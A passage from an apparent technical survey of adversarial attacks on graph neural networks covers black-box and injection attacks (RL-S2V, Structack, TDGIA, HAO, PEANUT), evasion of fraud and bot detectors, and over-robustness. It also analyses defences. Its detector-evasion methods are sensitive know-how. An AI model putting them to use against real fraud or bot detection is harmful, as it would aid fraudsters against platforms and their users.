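PR-BCD requires the victim model's weights, and Metattack requires every edge, feature and training label. Both assume that the attacker can change other people's links. A fraudster on a shopping site is unlikely to have any of this information or access. Some other attacks need only the model's predictions, others only the graph's links, and others only the ability to register new accounts. But each keeps some of the stronger assumptions, so an attacker who needs little information may still need a lot of access.

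### Learning from the model's answers

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V in the same year as Nettack. Jin and colleagues describe RL-S2V as the first black-box attack on graphs to use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high reward. The attack needs only the victim model's predicted class, not its weights, gradients or probabilities.

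An attack with a budget of m edge changes is a sequence of m steps. The state s is the current graph together with the target, and each action a adds or deletes one edge. After the last step, the attacker queries the model and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. Earlier steps earn nothing, so the agent has to learn how promising an unfinished attack is. It does this with a function Q(s, a), the final reward it expects if it makes change a now and the best changes afterwards:

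Q(s_t, a_t) = max over a′ of Q(s_{t+1}, a′) for t < m, and Q(s_m, a_m) = the final reward.

In principle, this allows the agent to make a first change that pays off only after a second, which Nettack's greedy search would miss.

Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so RL-S2V chooses the two ends of an edge one after the other. On Cora, it scores about 5,400 nodes per change instead of 3.7 million pairs. The same small GNN computes the scores for every target, so the agent can also attack targets on which it has never queried the model.

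Dai and colleagues first tested the attack on whole graphs. They generated 15,000 random graphs and trained a GNN to tell whether each had one, two or three separate components. The true answer is easy to compute, so they could reject any change that altered it. On graphs of 90–100 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of a GNN with five rounds of message passing from 98.2% to 64.7%, while random changes lowered it to 82.8%. On new graphs that the agent could not query, accuracy fell to 61.3%. On graphs of 15–20 nodes, accuracy after the attack was 91.3% with five rounds but only 41.9% with three, presumably because five rounds cover most of such a small graph.

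For node classification, the attacker could delete only one edge, within two hops of the target. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the result of trying every permitted deletion.

| Graph | Clean | Random deletion | RL-S2V | Best deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 67.6 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Cora | 81.0 | 78.5 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| PubMed | 79.9 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
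| Transactions | 88.7 | 87.4 | 85.4 | 85.2 |

RL-S2V came close to the limit on all four graphs. A white-box gradient attack did no better overall, so hiding the weights gave little protection. But there were so few possible deletions that an attacker who can query the model freely could try them all. The learned agent is more useful against targets it cannot query, though it was weaker there. On a second set of Cora papers, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while the best possible attack would have lowered it to 70.8%. According to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a later method, ReWatt, outperformed RL-S2V, and ReWatt's developers credit this partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges.

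The transaction graph covers one day at an e-commerce company, and its 2.4 million nodes are buyers, sellers and credit cards. The GCN classified transactions as normal or abnormal. RL-S2V lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points, or about 26 extra errors among 812 test cases. Accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed fraud, so this drop does not show how much more fraud would get through. The data were real, but Dai and colleagues attacked a recorded graph and a model they had trained themselves. Their attacker also had to delete a recorded link, which a fraudster can hardly do after the transaction, though the fraudster might avoid creating the link.

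### Using nothing but the links

Nettack still did serious damage with access to only a tenth of the graph, but it needed the features and labels in that part. In *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021), the attacker has only the adjacency matrix, without the features, the labels or the model.

Structack relies on two regularities. One concerns degree. In a linear GCN with K layers, the influence of a neighbour w's features on node u is

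1/√(d_u · d_w) · Σ Π 1/d_v,

where the sum runs over all K-step paths between the two nodes and the product over the nodes in between. A fake edge therefore has the most influence when both of its ends have few links. The other regularity concerns distance. Nodes in the same densely linked community tend to share a class, and paths between communities tend to be longer, so an edge between two distant nodes probably joins different classes.

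With a budget of k edges, Structack picks the 2k nodes with the lowest centrality, measured for example by degree or PageRank. It splits them into two halves and links each node in one half to a node in the other, choosing the pairs to minimize their total structural similarity. Hussain and colleagues compared 24 combinations of centrality and similarity measures and found no significant difference among the best seven. The choice of nodes mattered more than how the attack paired them.

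The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent after each attack changed 5% of the edges. For Structack, it shows the range across those seven versions.

| Graph | Clean | Random edges | Structack | Metattack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.3–71.9 | 69.2 | 63.8 |
| Cora | 83.4 | 80.6 | 78.4–79.0 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Cora-ML | 85.1 | 82.2 | 80.1–80.5 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| PolBlogs | 94.7 | 83.6 | 75.3–78.9 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
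| PubMed | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.2–84.8 | – | 82.6 |

Structack did about as well as the informed attacks on Cora-ML and PolBlogs but had practically no effect on Citeseer. The Cora-ML comparison probably overstates Structack's relative strength, because Liu and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both used Metattack to reduce a GCN's accuracy to about 76% at the same budget. Structack's clearest advantage is speed. Its fastest version took under two minutes on PubMed, where PGD took 26 hours without a graphics card and Metattack had not finished after three weeks.

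Structack is also easy to notice. Hussain and colleagues tested whether the clean and changed graphs could be told apart statistically by their degrees or clustering coefficients. On Cora-ML, Structack escaped detection only when its changes amounted to at most 0.5–0.75% of the edges, compared with 1% for Metattack and 5% for PGD. No version of Structack passed above 1% on any graph, so its 5% attacks in the table would all have failed the test. However, a defender would need a clean copy of the graph for this comparison, and real networks change all the time even without an attack.

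The larger difficulty is that Structack requires the attacker to link pairs of strangers, which Hussain and colleagues concede might not be possible in real attacks. On a social network, a user can normally connect their own account to others but cannot make two other people friends.

### Adding nodes instead of editing links

In *node injection*, an outside attacker adds new nodes to the graph and chooses their features and links, leaving all existing nodes and edges unchanged. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a citation network, where nobody can easily change the references of a published paper but anyone can try to publish fake papers that cite it. The 2020 paper on NIPA, an earlier injection attack, made a similar argument about forged accounts. The argument is strongest for links that need no consent, such as citations or follows.

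The changed graph has the matrices

A′ = [ A, V ; Vᵀ, A_I ] and X′ = [ X ; X_I ],

where semicolons separate rows of blocks, V contains the links between old and new nodes, A_I the links among the new ones, and X_I their features. Instead of counting edge changes, the budget limits the number of new nodes, the links each may have and the range of their features.

KDD-CUP 2020, a data-mining competition, set this task on a citation network of 659,574 papers. Attackers had no access to the victim models. After training, they could add 500 nodes with up to 100 links each to cause errors on 50,000 target papers. Most of the top attacks cut a plain GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to below 35%. Against the 12 best defences submitted, the strongest top attack lowered weighted average accuracy only from 68.6% to 64.9%.

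Zou and colleagues then lowered it to 60.5% with their own attack, TDGIA. It trains a surrogate GCN and adds nodes in batches. For each batch, it first links the new nodes to the targets with the highest score

( α · p_v + 1 − α ) · ( k₁/√(d_v · d) + k₂/d_v ),

where d_v is the target's degree, d is the link limit for a new node, p_v is the surrogate's probability for the class it originally predicted, and α, k₁ and k₂ are constants. The score favours targets with few links that the attack has not yet misled. The two terms in the second bracket match the weight of a new edge in a GCN and in a GNN that takes a plain average over neighbours.

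TDGIA then optimises the new nodes' features to minimise the average of

max( r + ln p_v, 0 )².

Once p_v falls below e^(−r), the target no longer contributes to the loss, so the attack stops optimizing against it. On the competition graph, choosing the links by this score almost doubled the damage compared with spreading them evenly. With 500 new nodes on ogbn-arxiv, TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy of seven GNNs from 71.3% to 58.5%, while the next best attack lowered it to 67.0%.

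### Why injected nodes are harmful and easy to filter

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proved that, against an undefended linear GNN with fixed weights, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best attack on edges between existing nodes, with an equal or smaller budget. The central step of the proof converts an edge attack into an injection attack. If the edge attack adds an edge between u and v, the injection attack can instead place a new node w between them and choose w's features so that the effect on u is the same. It can then adjust those features further to do more damage. Part of this advantage comes from counting each new node as one change, even though the node brings several links and a full set of features.

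The freedom to choose features also makes the attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues measured a node's homophily by the cosine similarity between its features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. They showed that as the attack optimises w, the similarity between w and the target keeps falling. A defence can therefore delete edges between dissimilar nodes before the GNN uses them. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions about the features, that this defence makes injection less harmful than adding ordinary edges.

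Their remedy, the *harmonious adversarial objective* (HAO), rewards the attacker for blending in. The attack minimises

L_atk − λ · (average homophily of the injected nodes),

where λ sets the importance of blending in. A small example shows why a similar node can still do harm. Suppose a target has the features (1, 1, 0), and the model's score for the true class over its rival is 0.2 times the first feature, plus the second, minus the third. If features may range from −1 to 1, the most harmful neighbour is (−1, −1, 1), with a score of −2.2, but its cosine similarity to the target is −0.82 and a filter would remove it. A neighbour with features (1, 0, 1) has a score of −0.8 and a similarity of 0.5. It shares the feature that the model barely uses and differs in the ones that matter.

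Chen and colleagues tested HAO against 38 defence models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the most accurate model in each group after the attack. The homophily defences remove or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes, and the combined defences add layer normalisation or adversarial training to robust models. AGIA is an injection attack by Chen and colleagues that uses gradients to choose edges.

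| Graph and attack | Homophily defences | Same, with HAO | Combined defences | Same, with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 85.7 | – | 87.3 | – |
| Cora, TDGIA | 83.4 | 57.0 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Cora, AGIA | 83.4 | 47.2 | 85.8 | 75.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv, none | 70.8 | – | 71.4 | – |
| ogbn-arxiv, TDGIA | 64.5 | 49.4 | 71.0 | 63.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv, AGIA | 68.1 | 59.3 | 71.0 | 69.9 |

HAO defeated the homophily defences on Cora, where even a network that does not use the links reaches 61.8% accuracy. The combined defences resisted it much better. Blending in also makes the attack somewhat less damaging to undefended models, so the overall gain can be small. Adding HAO to TDGIA on ogbn-arxiv lowered accuracy, averaged over all models, only from 49.7% to 49.5%.

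Later injection attacks were designed to need less information or to coordinate the attacker's choices better. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) describes an attack that relies on queries and preserves homophily without a separate penalty. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use reinforcement learning to choose features and edges together, because earlier black-box attacks typically chose them separately.

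### PEANUT: one query and an eigenvector

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) reduced the attack to a single query, with no surrogate model, gradients or training. The attacker reads the model's output scores for all nodes, computes an eigenvector from them and uses it to set the weights of the links to the nodes it adds.

The idea comes from a two-layer linear GCN, Z = S²H, where S is the normalised adjacency matrix and H = XW contains each node's class scores from its own features. The new nodes have all-zero features and no links among themselves. Let S_v contain the weights of their links to the real nodes. Squaring the enlarged matrix shows that the real nodes' outputs change by

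Z′ − Z = S_v S_vᵀ H.

The new nodes have no information of their own to pass on, so they act as relays. In the first layer they collect the real nodes' scores, and in the second they send the mixture back. If the squared weights may sum to at most Δ², then

‖S_v S_vᵀ H‖² = tr( (S_v S_vᵀ)² H Hᵀ ) ≤ Δ⁴ · λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of HHᵀ. The attack reaches this limit with S_v = Δ · u₁vᵀ. Here u₁ is the eigenvector for λ₁, and v is any vector of length 1, which divides the weight among the new nodes.

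An attacker without access to the weights cannot compute H, so PEANUT uses the outputs Z instead. Kohli and Sikdar justify the substitution with an inequality, but its last step equates the damage with an upper bound on the damage, so the argument is not a proof. Their measurements support the substitution better, since using Z changed the outputs about as much as using H did, and more on PubMed.

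Kohli and Sikdar point out that a large change in the scores need not change any prediction. It often does, probably because every affected node moves towards the same class. Substituting the best S_v gives Z′ − Z = Δ² · u₁(u₁ᵀH), which adds a multiple of the same row of class scores to every node's scores. The attack also sets negative link weights to zero, because a defender could easily filter them out, so none of the multiples is negative.

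The most extreme result fits this explanation. When the attacker could write directly into the normalised matrix, adding two nodes reduced a linear GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.9% to 27.7%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged here over the seven classes, fell to 6.2%. A model that put every paper into one class and was right 27.7% of the time would have the same average F1, (2 · 0.277/1.277)/7.

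Usually the attacker can change only the ordinary adjacency matrix, which the model then normalises. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the linear GCN loses in that case, for different numbers of new nodes, given as a share of the original nodes. The random attack uses the same kind of weighted links.

| Graph and attack | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, PEANUT | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 |
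| Cora, random weights | 0.9 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| Citeseer, PEANUT | 0.2 | 8.9 | 30.3 |
| Citeseer, random weights | 0.3 | 6.4 | 23.9 |
| PubMed, PEANUT | 6.3 | 35.5 | 42.1 |
| PubMed, random weights | 7.9 | 29.4 | 38.5 |

With 1% new nodes, PEANUT did almost nothing on Cora and Citeseer and was slightly weaker than random weights on all three graphs. With 5% on Cora, PEANUT and random weights both did much more damage than TDGIA, which lowered the model's score by 16.0 points. The eigenvector therefore explains only a small part of the effect. This is a good reason to include random baselines such as L1D-RND, which *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes.

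Most of the damage seems to come from allowing fractional links. The budget limits the sum of squared weights, so links with small weights use very little of it. For 5% on Cora, the formula Kohli and Sikdar give sets Δ to 25, enough for 625 ordinary links. If the attacker spreads the same budget evenly over every possible link between the 135 new nodes and the 2,708 papers, the total weight is about 15,000, nearly three times that of all the real links.

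A system that accepts only links of weight 0 or 1 would block this version of the attack, and Kohli and Sikdar leave improving a whole-link version to future work. Removing edges between nodes whose features overlap little also helps. With this filter on Cora, adding 5% new nodes with features copied from random papers lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4 points, though the filter itself had already reduced clean accuracy to 83.5%. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours instead of adding them up, lost 3.1 points to new nodes with zero features but 54.5 to new nodes with random ones.

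Weighted links are normal in traffic forecasting, where they represent the distances between road sensors. In tests on three recorded traffic datasets, Kohli and Sikdar found that weights based only on node degree usually did more harm than PEANUT. On the largest network, even random weights did more harm than PEANUT.

### Fraud, bots and fake news

Studies of particular applications give the attacker powers closer to a real fraudster's. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) used several reinforcement-learning agents to simulate fraudsters who coordinate which news their accounts share. The attack degraded GNN-based detectors on two datasets of real news propagation, but it was not tested on a live platform.

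*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) considers a gang that adds new nodes to make its existing fraudulent nodes look harmless. The attacker chooses the features and links of all the new nodes at once and decides how many links each receives. The tests simulated spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud on five real-world graphs, again without attacking a detector in use.

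The attack in *My Brother Helps Me* (2023) requires less, adding only one account and one relationship to a social network so that a detector misses both an existing bot and the new one. It then converts the new node's optimised representation into account features that an attacker could set. This attack was also tested on network data, not on a running platform. The paper mentions other researchers who built their own bots instead of relying on public datasets, and found that existing detectors missed them. That is stronger evidence that bot detectors can fail, but it doesn't test whether optimised changes to a graph would work in practice.

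Zou et al. (TDGIA) and Kohli and Sikdar (PEANUT) argue that editing existing records is often unrealistic, but parts of their own attacks are unrealistic too. TDGIA's attacker reads the whole graph, every feature and the training labels. PEANUT's attacker sees every node's scores and can link new nodes to almost all of the existing ones. Few outsiders would have such access to a bank's transaction graph, although public citation or follower networks reveal much more. The target models may also be unrealistic. Bahi observes that the GNNs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed, so an attack that works on a benchmark model may not work on a company's system.

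## What harmful edges have in common, and whether they change the right answer

The attacks described so far search for harmful edges. If these edges shared a simple property, an attacker could pick them without searching, and a defender could find and delete them. Zügner and Günnemann looked for such a property in the changes Metattack made to Cora-ML. They found one strong pattern in the classes of the two nodes each edge connects, but it explained less of the damage than one might expect.

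### Links between classes

The table gives the share of Metattack's changes of each kind, using the Meta-Self version.

| | Nodes of the same class | Nodes of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Links removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Links added | 9.4% | 71.4% |

About 81% of the changes were insertions, and most of these joined papers from different classes. Insertions between classes and deletions within a class, which both make the graph less homophilous, made up 87% of the changes. The other 13% made it more homophilous, which looks like a waste of budget. Some of these may be mistakes, because the attack relies on predicted classes for the unlabelled papers and on gradients that only roughly estimate an edge's effect.

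Every change DICE makes lowers homophily, yet with the same budget of 399 changes it did less than a fifth as much damage to the GCN as Metattack. Only about half of DICE's changes are insertions, so it adds about 200 links between classes. At the shares in the table, Metattack would add about 285. Having 1.4 times as many links can hardly explain more than five times as much damage, so it must matter which nodes of different classes the attacker joins.

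Zügner and Günnemann compared the inserted edges with the original ones on three other properties: the length of the shortest path between the two nodes before the edge was added, the edge's betweenness centrality (how many shortest paths run along it) and the degrees of the two nodes. None clearly separated the two groups. Metattack's edges were slightly more likely to join nodes that were far apart and had few links, two tendencies on which Hussain and colleagues later built Structack. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann still considered it an open question why these edges do so much harm.

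### Nodes with few links, and nodes with labels

Harmful edges tend to touch labelled nodes. Yoon and colleagues found that nearly all of Metattack's changes on Citeseer did. DICE picks nodes without regard to labels, so with a tenth of the nodes labelled, only about 19% of its new links would touch one. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same concentration. When Metattack changed 20% of a graph's edges overall, the rate of change among the training nodes exceeded 100%. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because very few edges join two training nodes to begin with, only about 1% if a tenth of the nodes are labelled at random.

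Attacks on single nodes follow a different pattern. *GUARD* (2022) counts how often three such attacks, including SGA, chose each node as the other end of a changed edge. Fifty nodes accounted for almost 90% of the selections on Cora, where they make up about 2% of the graph, and almost 80% on PubMed, where they make up about 0.3%. Most of the frequently chosen nodes had at most two links.

Attacks prefer low-degree nodes because a GCN gives a new link more weight when the node at its other end has few links. The best node to connect to the target therefore has few links and features that point strongly to a rival class. Neither property depends much on the target, which is probably why the attacks keep choosing the same nodes.

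In *DeepInsight*, Zhu and colleagues derived a similar preference from Nettack's formula, along with a tendency to create common neighbours between the target and other nodes. They then trained a classifier to recognise attacked samples from 17 measurements of a node and its surroundings. The most useful measurement alone gave an accuracy above 75% against Nettack, around 90% against Metattack and up to 98% against a greedy gradient attack. Several changes around one node can shift its surroundings noticeably even if each new edge looks ordinary, so this result need not contradict the finding that Metattack's edges do not stand out. Accuracy on prepared samples does not show how many false alarms the classifier would raise in a graph where almost every node is untouched.

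The preference for low degrees isn't universal either. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) attacked DeepWalk, which has no GCN layers. The harmful edges they found on Cora involved nodes of low, medium and high degree, and neither degree nor edge centrality could identify them. The extended journal version of the Nettack paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), still presents the patterns it identifies as a first step towards detecting attacks. The evidence above suggests that such patterns depend on the combination of attack and model, and that class difference is the most general of them.

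### Why links between classes do harm

In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved for a simplified case that an effective attack must lower homophily. They assumed every node's features indicate its class equally clearly, and all nodes near the target have the same number of links, d. A share h of each node's neighbours belongs to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The model is a two-layer linear GNN that averages over each node and its neighbours. The attacker makes one change after training.

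If homophily h is above 1/C, where C is the number of classes and 1/C is the share that random linking would produce, the attacker's loss rises only when the attacker adds a link to another class or removes a link within the class. A change at the target also does more harm than one further away. The converse of the theorem does not hold, since a change can lower homophily and still do little damage, as most of DICE's changes do.

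In a heterophilous graph, the result depends on the degree of the node at the other end of the changed edge, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues name the *gambit node*. A gambit node with one or two links passes on mostly its own features, so linking it to a target of another class does harm, as before. A gambit node with many links passes on mostly its neighbours' features, and in a heterophilous graph these neighbours mostly belong to other classes. A well-connected node of the target's own class can then do harm by delivering evidence for the wrong classes. For a target with d > C − 2, this reversal requires a gambit node whose degree d_a is at least

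(d + 2)(C − 1) / (d − C + 2),

and h must also be low enough. With five classes and a target with 20 links, the gambit node needs at least six links. If it has 50, the reversal occurs when h is below about 0.145.

The theory agrees well with what Nettack does on citation networks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues allowed it one edge change for each of 180 randomly chosen targets per graph. Across Cora, PubMed and Citeseer, 424 of these changes worked. All of them lowered homophily, and all but one were insertions.

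They also tested the Facebook network FB100, with two classes and h = 0.53, and the patent network Snap Patents, with five classes and h = 0.13. Only 50% of the effective changes on FB100 and 65% on Snap Patents increased heterophily when it was measured with the nodes' true classes. With two classes, random linking would give about 50%. But when they used the classes that a GCN predicted, the share was 100% on both graphs. Nettack joins the target to nodes that the model places in another class, whether or not the model is right.

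Almost all the gambit nodes in these two graphs had one or two links, and none had more than five. The experiments therefore support the theorem for gambit nodes with few links but hardly test the reversal, in which a well-connected node of the same class does harm.

The theory also suggests a change to the model. In a GCN layer, a node's own features go into the same average as its neighbours', so a new link dilutes them. A layer can instead keep a fixed weight α for the node's own representation:

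( (1 − α) Ā + αI ) X W,

where Ā averages over the neighbours only. Zhu, Jin and colleagues proved that, for h > 1/C and α > 1/(1 + d_a), one harmful change raises the attacker's loss by less than it would with the ordinary average. Several existing GNNs already treat a node's own features separately. In the table, which gives accuracy in per cent on Cora, GraphSAGE, GPR-GNN and APPNP do so and the first two models do not. Nettack's budget was the target's degree, and Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

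| Model | Nettack targets, clean | After Nettack | All test nodes, clean | After Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 18.3 | 83.1 | 32.0 |
| GAT | 84.4 | 13.9 | 83.7 | 41.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 36.7 | 82.2 | 54.7 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 | 21.7 | 81.8 | 48.3 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 58.3 | 72.9 | 62.6 |

The separate treatment helps, but the results range so widely that other features of the models must matter too. APPNP, the most robust of the five, was also about ten points less accurate on the clean graph. All the attacks used a simplified GCN as their surrogate, which favours models that differ from a GCN, so an attacker who targeted GraphSAGE or APPNP directly might do better.

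### When the right answer changes too

All these studies count an attack as successful when the model's prediction changes. This is a fair test only if the correct answer has stayed the same. A person can check this for images, but Günnemann (2022) observes in a textbook chapter that this is not possible in practice for graphs. In their experiments on counting components, Dai and colleagues could verify the correct answer by computing it from the graph, but a paper's topic cannot be computed this way.

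The problem is most serious for nodes with few links, which are the majority in most networks. If a paper has two links, both to papers on neural networks, and an attacker adds four links to papers on genetics, most of the evidence from its links now points to genetics. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) objected that if a model then changes its prediction to genetics, the new prediction may not be an error.

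To test how often this happens, they needed a referee that could determine the right answer before and after an attack. They obtained one by generating graphs from a known recipe, the *contextual stochastic block model* (CSBM). For each new node, the recipe works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose one of two classes.
2. Draw the node's features from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on a point that belongs to its class.
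3. Link the node to each existing node of its own class with probability p, and to each node of the other class with a lower probability q.

They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with 21 features, and set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15%. Each node then has on average about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 to the other, as in Cora. A parameter K, the distance between the centres of the two classes in standard deviations, controls how informative the features are.

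Because the process that generates the graphs is known, we can work out the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, meaning that no classifier makes fewer errors on average. It chooses the class that is more probable given the node's features, its links and the classes of all the other nodes. Gosch and colleagues used it to judge whether an attack changes the right answer, which happens when the attacked graph makes the other class more probable.

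### Finding the flip that changes the answer

The referee's decision comes down to a sum. Take the logarithm of the odds that the node belongs to its original class. Every link to that class multiplies the odds by p/q, and every link to the other class divides them by p/q, so

log-odds = features + (s − o) · log(p/q),

where s and o are the numbers of links to the original class and to the other class. The missing links contribute small terms, which almost cancel when the classes are of equal size. Here log(p/q) = log 4.2 = 1.44 to two decimals. The features of a node at the centre of its class contribute K²/2.

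Suppose K = 1 and the target has three links to its own class and one to the other. Its log-odds are 0.5 + 2 · log 4.2, or about 3.37. The attacker adds links to the other class.

| Links added | Own class | Other class | Log-odds | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.37 | 97% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.94 | 28% |

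The right answer changes at the third link, so a model that switches class after one or two links has been misled, but one that switches after three is correct. Removing a link within the class has the same effect on the log-odds as adding one to the other class. The target in the earlier five-node example started with two links to its own class and none to the other, so it would also cross the boundary at the third of its four changes. Nettack's surrogate still predicted the original class at that point.

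Gosch and colleagues proved that adding links to the other class and removing links within the class, in any order, changes the reference classifier's answer with the fewest edits. DICE follows this strategy, yet it is one of the weaker attacks on a GCN. The reference classifier gives every link the same weight, while a GCN gives more weight to a link from a node with few other links, and a neighbour with extreme features can easily change its prediction. Strong attacks exploit these differences. On CSBM graphs, then, the difference in class determines how a new link affects the right answer, and the other patterns determine how much more the model's prediction shifts than it should.

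### How often common budgets cross the boundary

The next table shows how often adding a given number of links to the other class changed the right answer. The first two columns of figures give the referee's accuracy with and without the links. All figures are percentages.

| K | Features only | Features and links | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
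| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 73.0 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The last column uses the budget from the 2018 Nettack experiments, which is large enough to change the right answer for nearly every node when features are weak or moderate. A budget of one link rarely does so, and using it could avoid much of the disagreement over what counts as a small change. Global budgets are even looser. Gosch and colleagues point out that 5% of Cora's edges is 263 changes, and an attacker may put any number of them on the same node.

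The numbers fall as K rises because the features outweigh more links. At K = 1, average features are worth about a third of a link (0.5/1.44). At K = 3 they are worth about three links, and at K = 5 almost nine. It is uncertain which row best describes a real citation network. On Citeseer, a clean GCN using the citations beat a classifier that used only the words by less than four points, which is closest to the gap at K = 3. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's network lost 26 points without its links, which is closer to K = 1. This comparison is only a rough guide, because both graphs have more than two classes and the models had few labels.

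### Robust past the point of change

A model can also fail in the opposite way. Gosch and colleagues call a model *over-robust* at a node if it agrees with the referee on the clean graph but keeps its prediction after the right answer has changed.

Standard tests count this failure as robustness. If the attacker may add four links to the earlier target, which already has four, a model that never changes its prediction is scored as resisting all four additions, but the right answer stays the same only for the first two. Half of the model's measured robustness at this node is therefore over-robustness. For a whole graph, Gosch and colleagues divided the number of changes the model resisted at each node by the node's degree, averaged over the nodes, and calculated what share of that average lay beyond the boundary where the right answer changes.

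They used established attacks and a deliberately weak one, ℓ₂-weak, which links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. The table gives over-robustness in per cent for K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the target's degree. The MLP is a neural network that ignores the links.

| Model | ℓ₂-weak | DICE | SGA | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3 | 29.2 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
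| GAT | 29.2 | 27.9 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 17.7 |
| APPNP | 30.1 | 27.8 | 18.5 | 10.1 |
| MLP | 35.6 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 26.4 |
| Label propagation | 13.7 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

All the GNNs that Gosch and colleagues tested were over-robust. Under the ℓ₂-weak attack, their over-robustness was close to that of the MLP, which ignores the links and so shows the most over-robustness that attack can reveal.

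The result depends strongly on the attack, which matters for the older literature. At K = 2, a GCN's over-robustness was 14.1% against ℓ₂-weak but only 0.8% against Nettack, so the same model can underreact to inconspicuous links while overreacting to well-chosen ones. Although Nettack's budget allowed further changes to the graph, the GCN almost always changed its prediction before the right answer changed, so Nettack's successes there really did fool the model.

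The objection therefore applies more to claims of robustness than to Nettack. An MLP resists every structure attack, and 19.2% of its measured robustness against Nettack at K = 2 was over-robustness. Any defence that kept all its predictions unchanged within this budget would have much the same fault. However, Gosch and colleagues found that models rank in the same order by ordinary robustness as by the stricter measure if the attack is strong. Under weak attacks, the order can change considerably.

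### What label propagation adds

GNNs such as GCNs miss these changes because they receive the features of a node's neighbours but not the neighbours' classes. If a new neighbour comes from the other class but has features like the target's, a GCN treats it as another member of the target's class. The referee is also given the neighbour's class, so it counts the link as evidence that the target isn't in that class.

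*Label propagation* is an older method that uses the known classes directly. It starts from a matrix Y with a row for each node, which contains a 1 in the column of the node's class if that is known and zeros otherwise. It then spreads these values along the links by repeating

F ← α D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) F + (1 − α) Y,

and assigns each node to the class with the highest value in its row of F. To combine it with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues filled the rows of the unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predicted probabilities.

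This method reduced the GCN's over-robustness against ℓ₂-weak from 30.3% to 20.9% at K = 0.5 and raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%. When the links mattered, it often improved resistance to genuine adversarial attacks too. Gosch and colleagues say the method does not reduce accuracy, which is true when the features are weak. With strong features, the GCN's accuracy fell slightly, from 94.0% to 93.2% at K = 3 and from 96.0% to 94.7% at K = 5.

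The large gain at K = 0.5 also shows how far the plain GCN was below the referee's 90.3%. Label propagation alone, without features, reached 89.2%. In these experiments, nearly all of a target's neighbours had known classes. That advantage disappears in the usual benchmark setting, where only a few per cent of nodes are labelled.

### Why keeping the degrees does not keep the meaning

Nettack's test on the degree distribution does not prevent such changes of meaning, as Gosch and colleagues showed with a simple counterexample. An attacker removes a link between i and j, both in the first class, and a link between u and v, both in the second, then adds links from i to v and from u to j. Every node has as many links as before, so the statistic Λ in Nettack's test stays at exactly zero, but both new links join different classes. Each of the four nodes loses a link to its own class and gains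 one to the other, which lowers its log-odds in the referee's sum by 2.87. Repeating the exchange turns a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without changing any node's degree.

They also checked this by experiment. Node degrees in CSBM graphs do not follow a power law, so they also generated graphs with a second model, in which new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges. The over-robustness they measured was almost the same whether they ran Nettack with or without the degree test.

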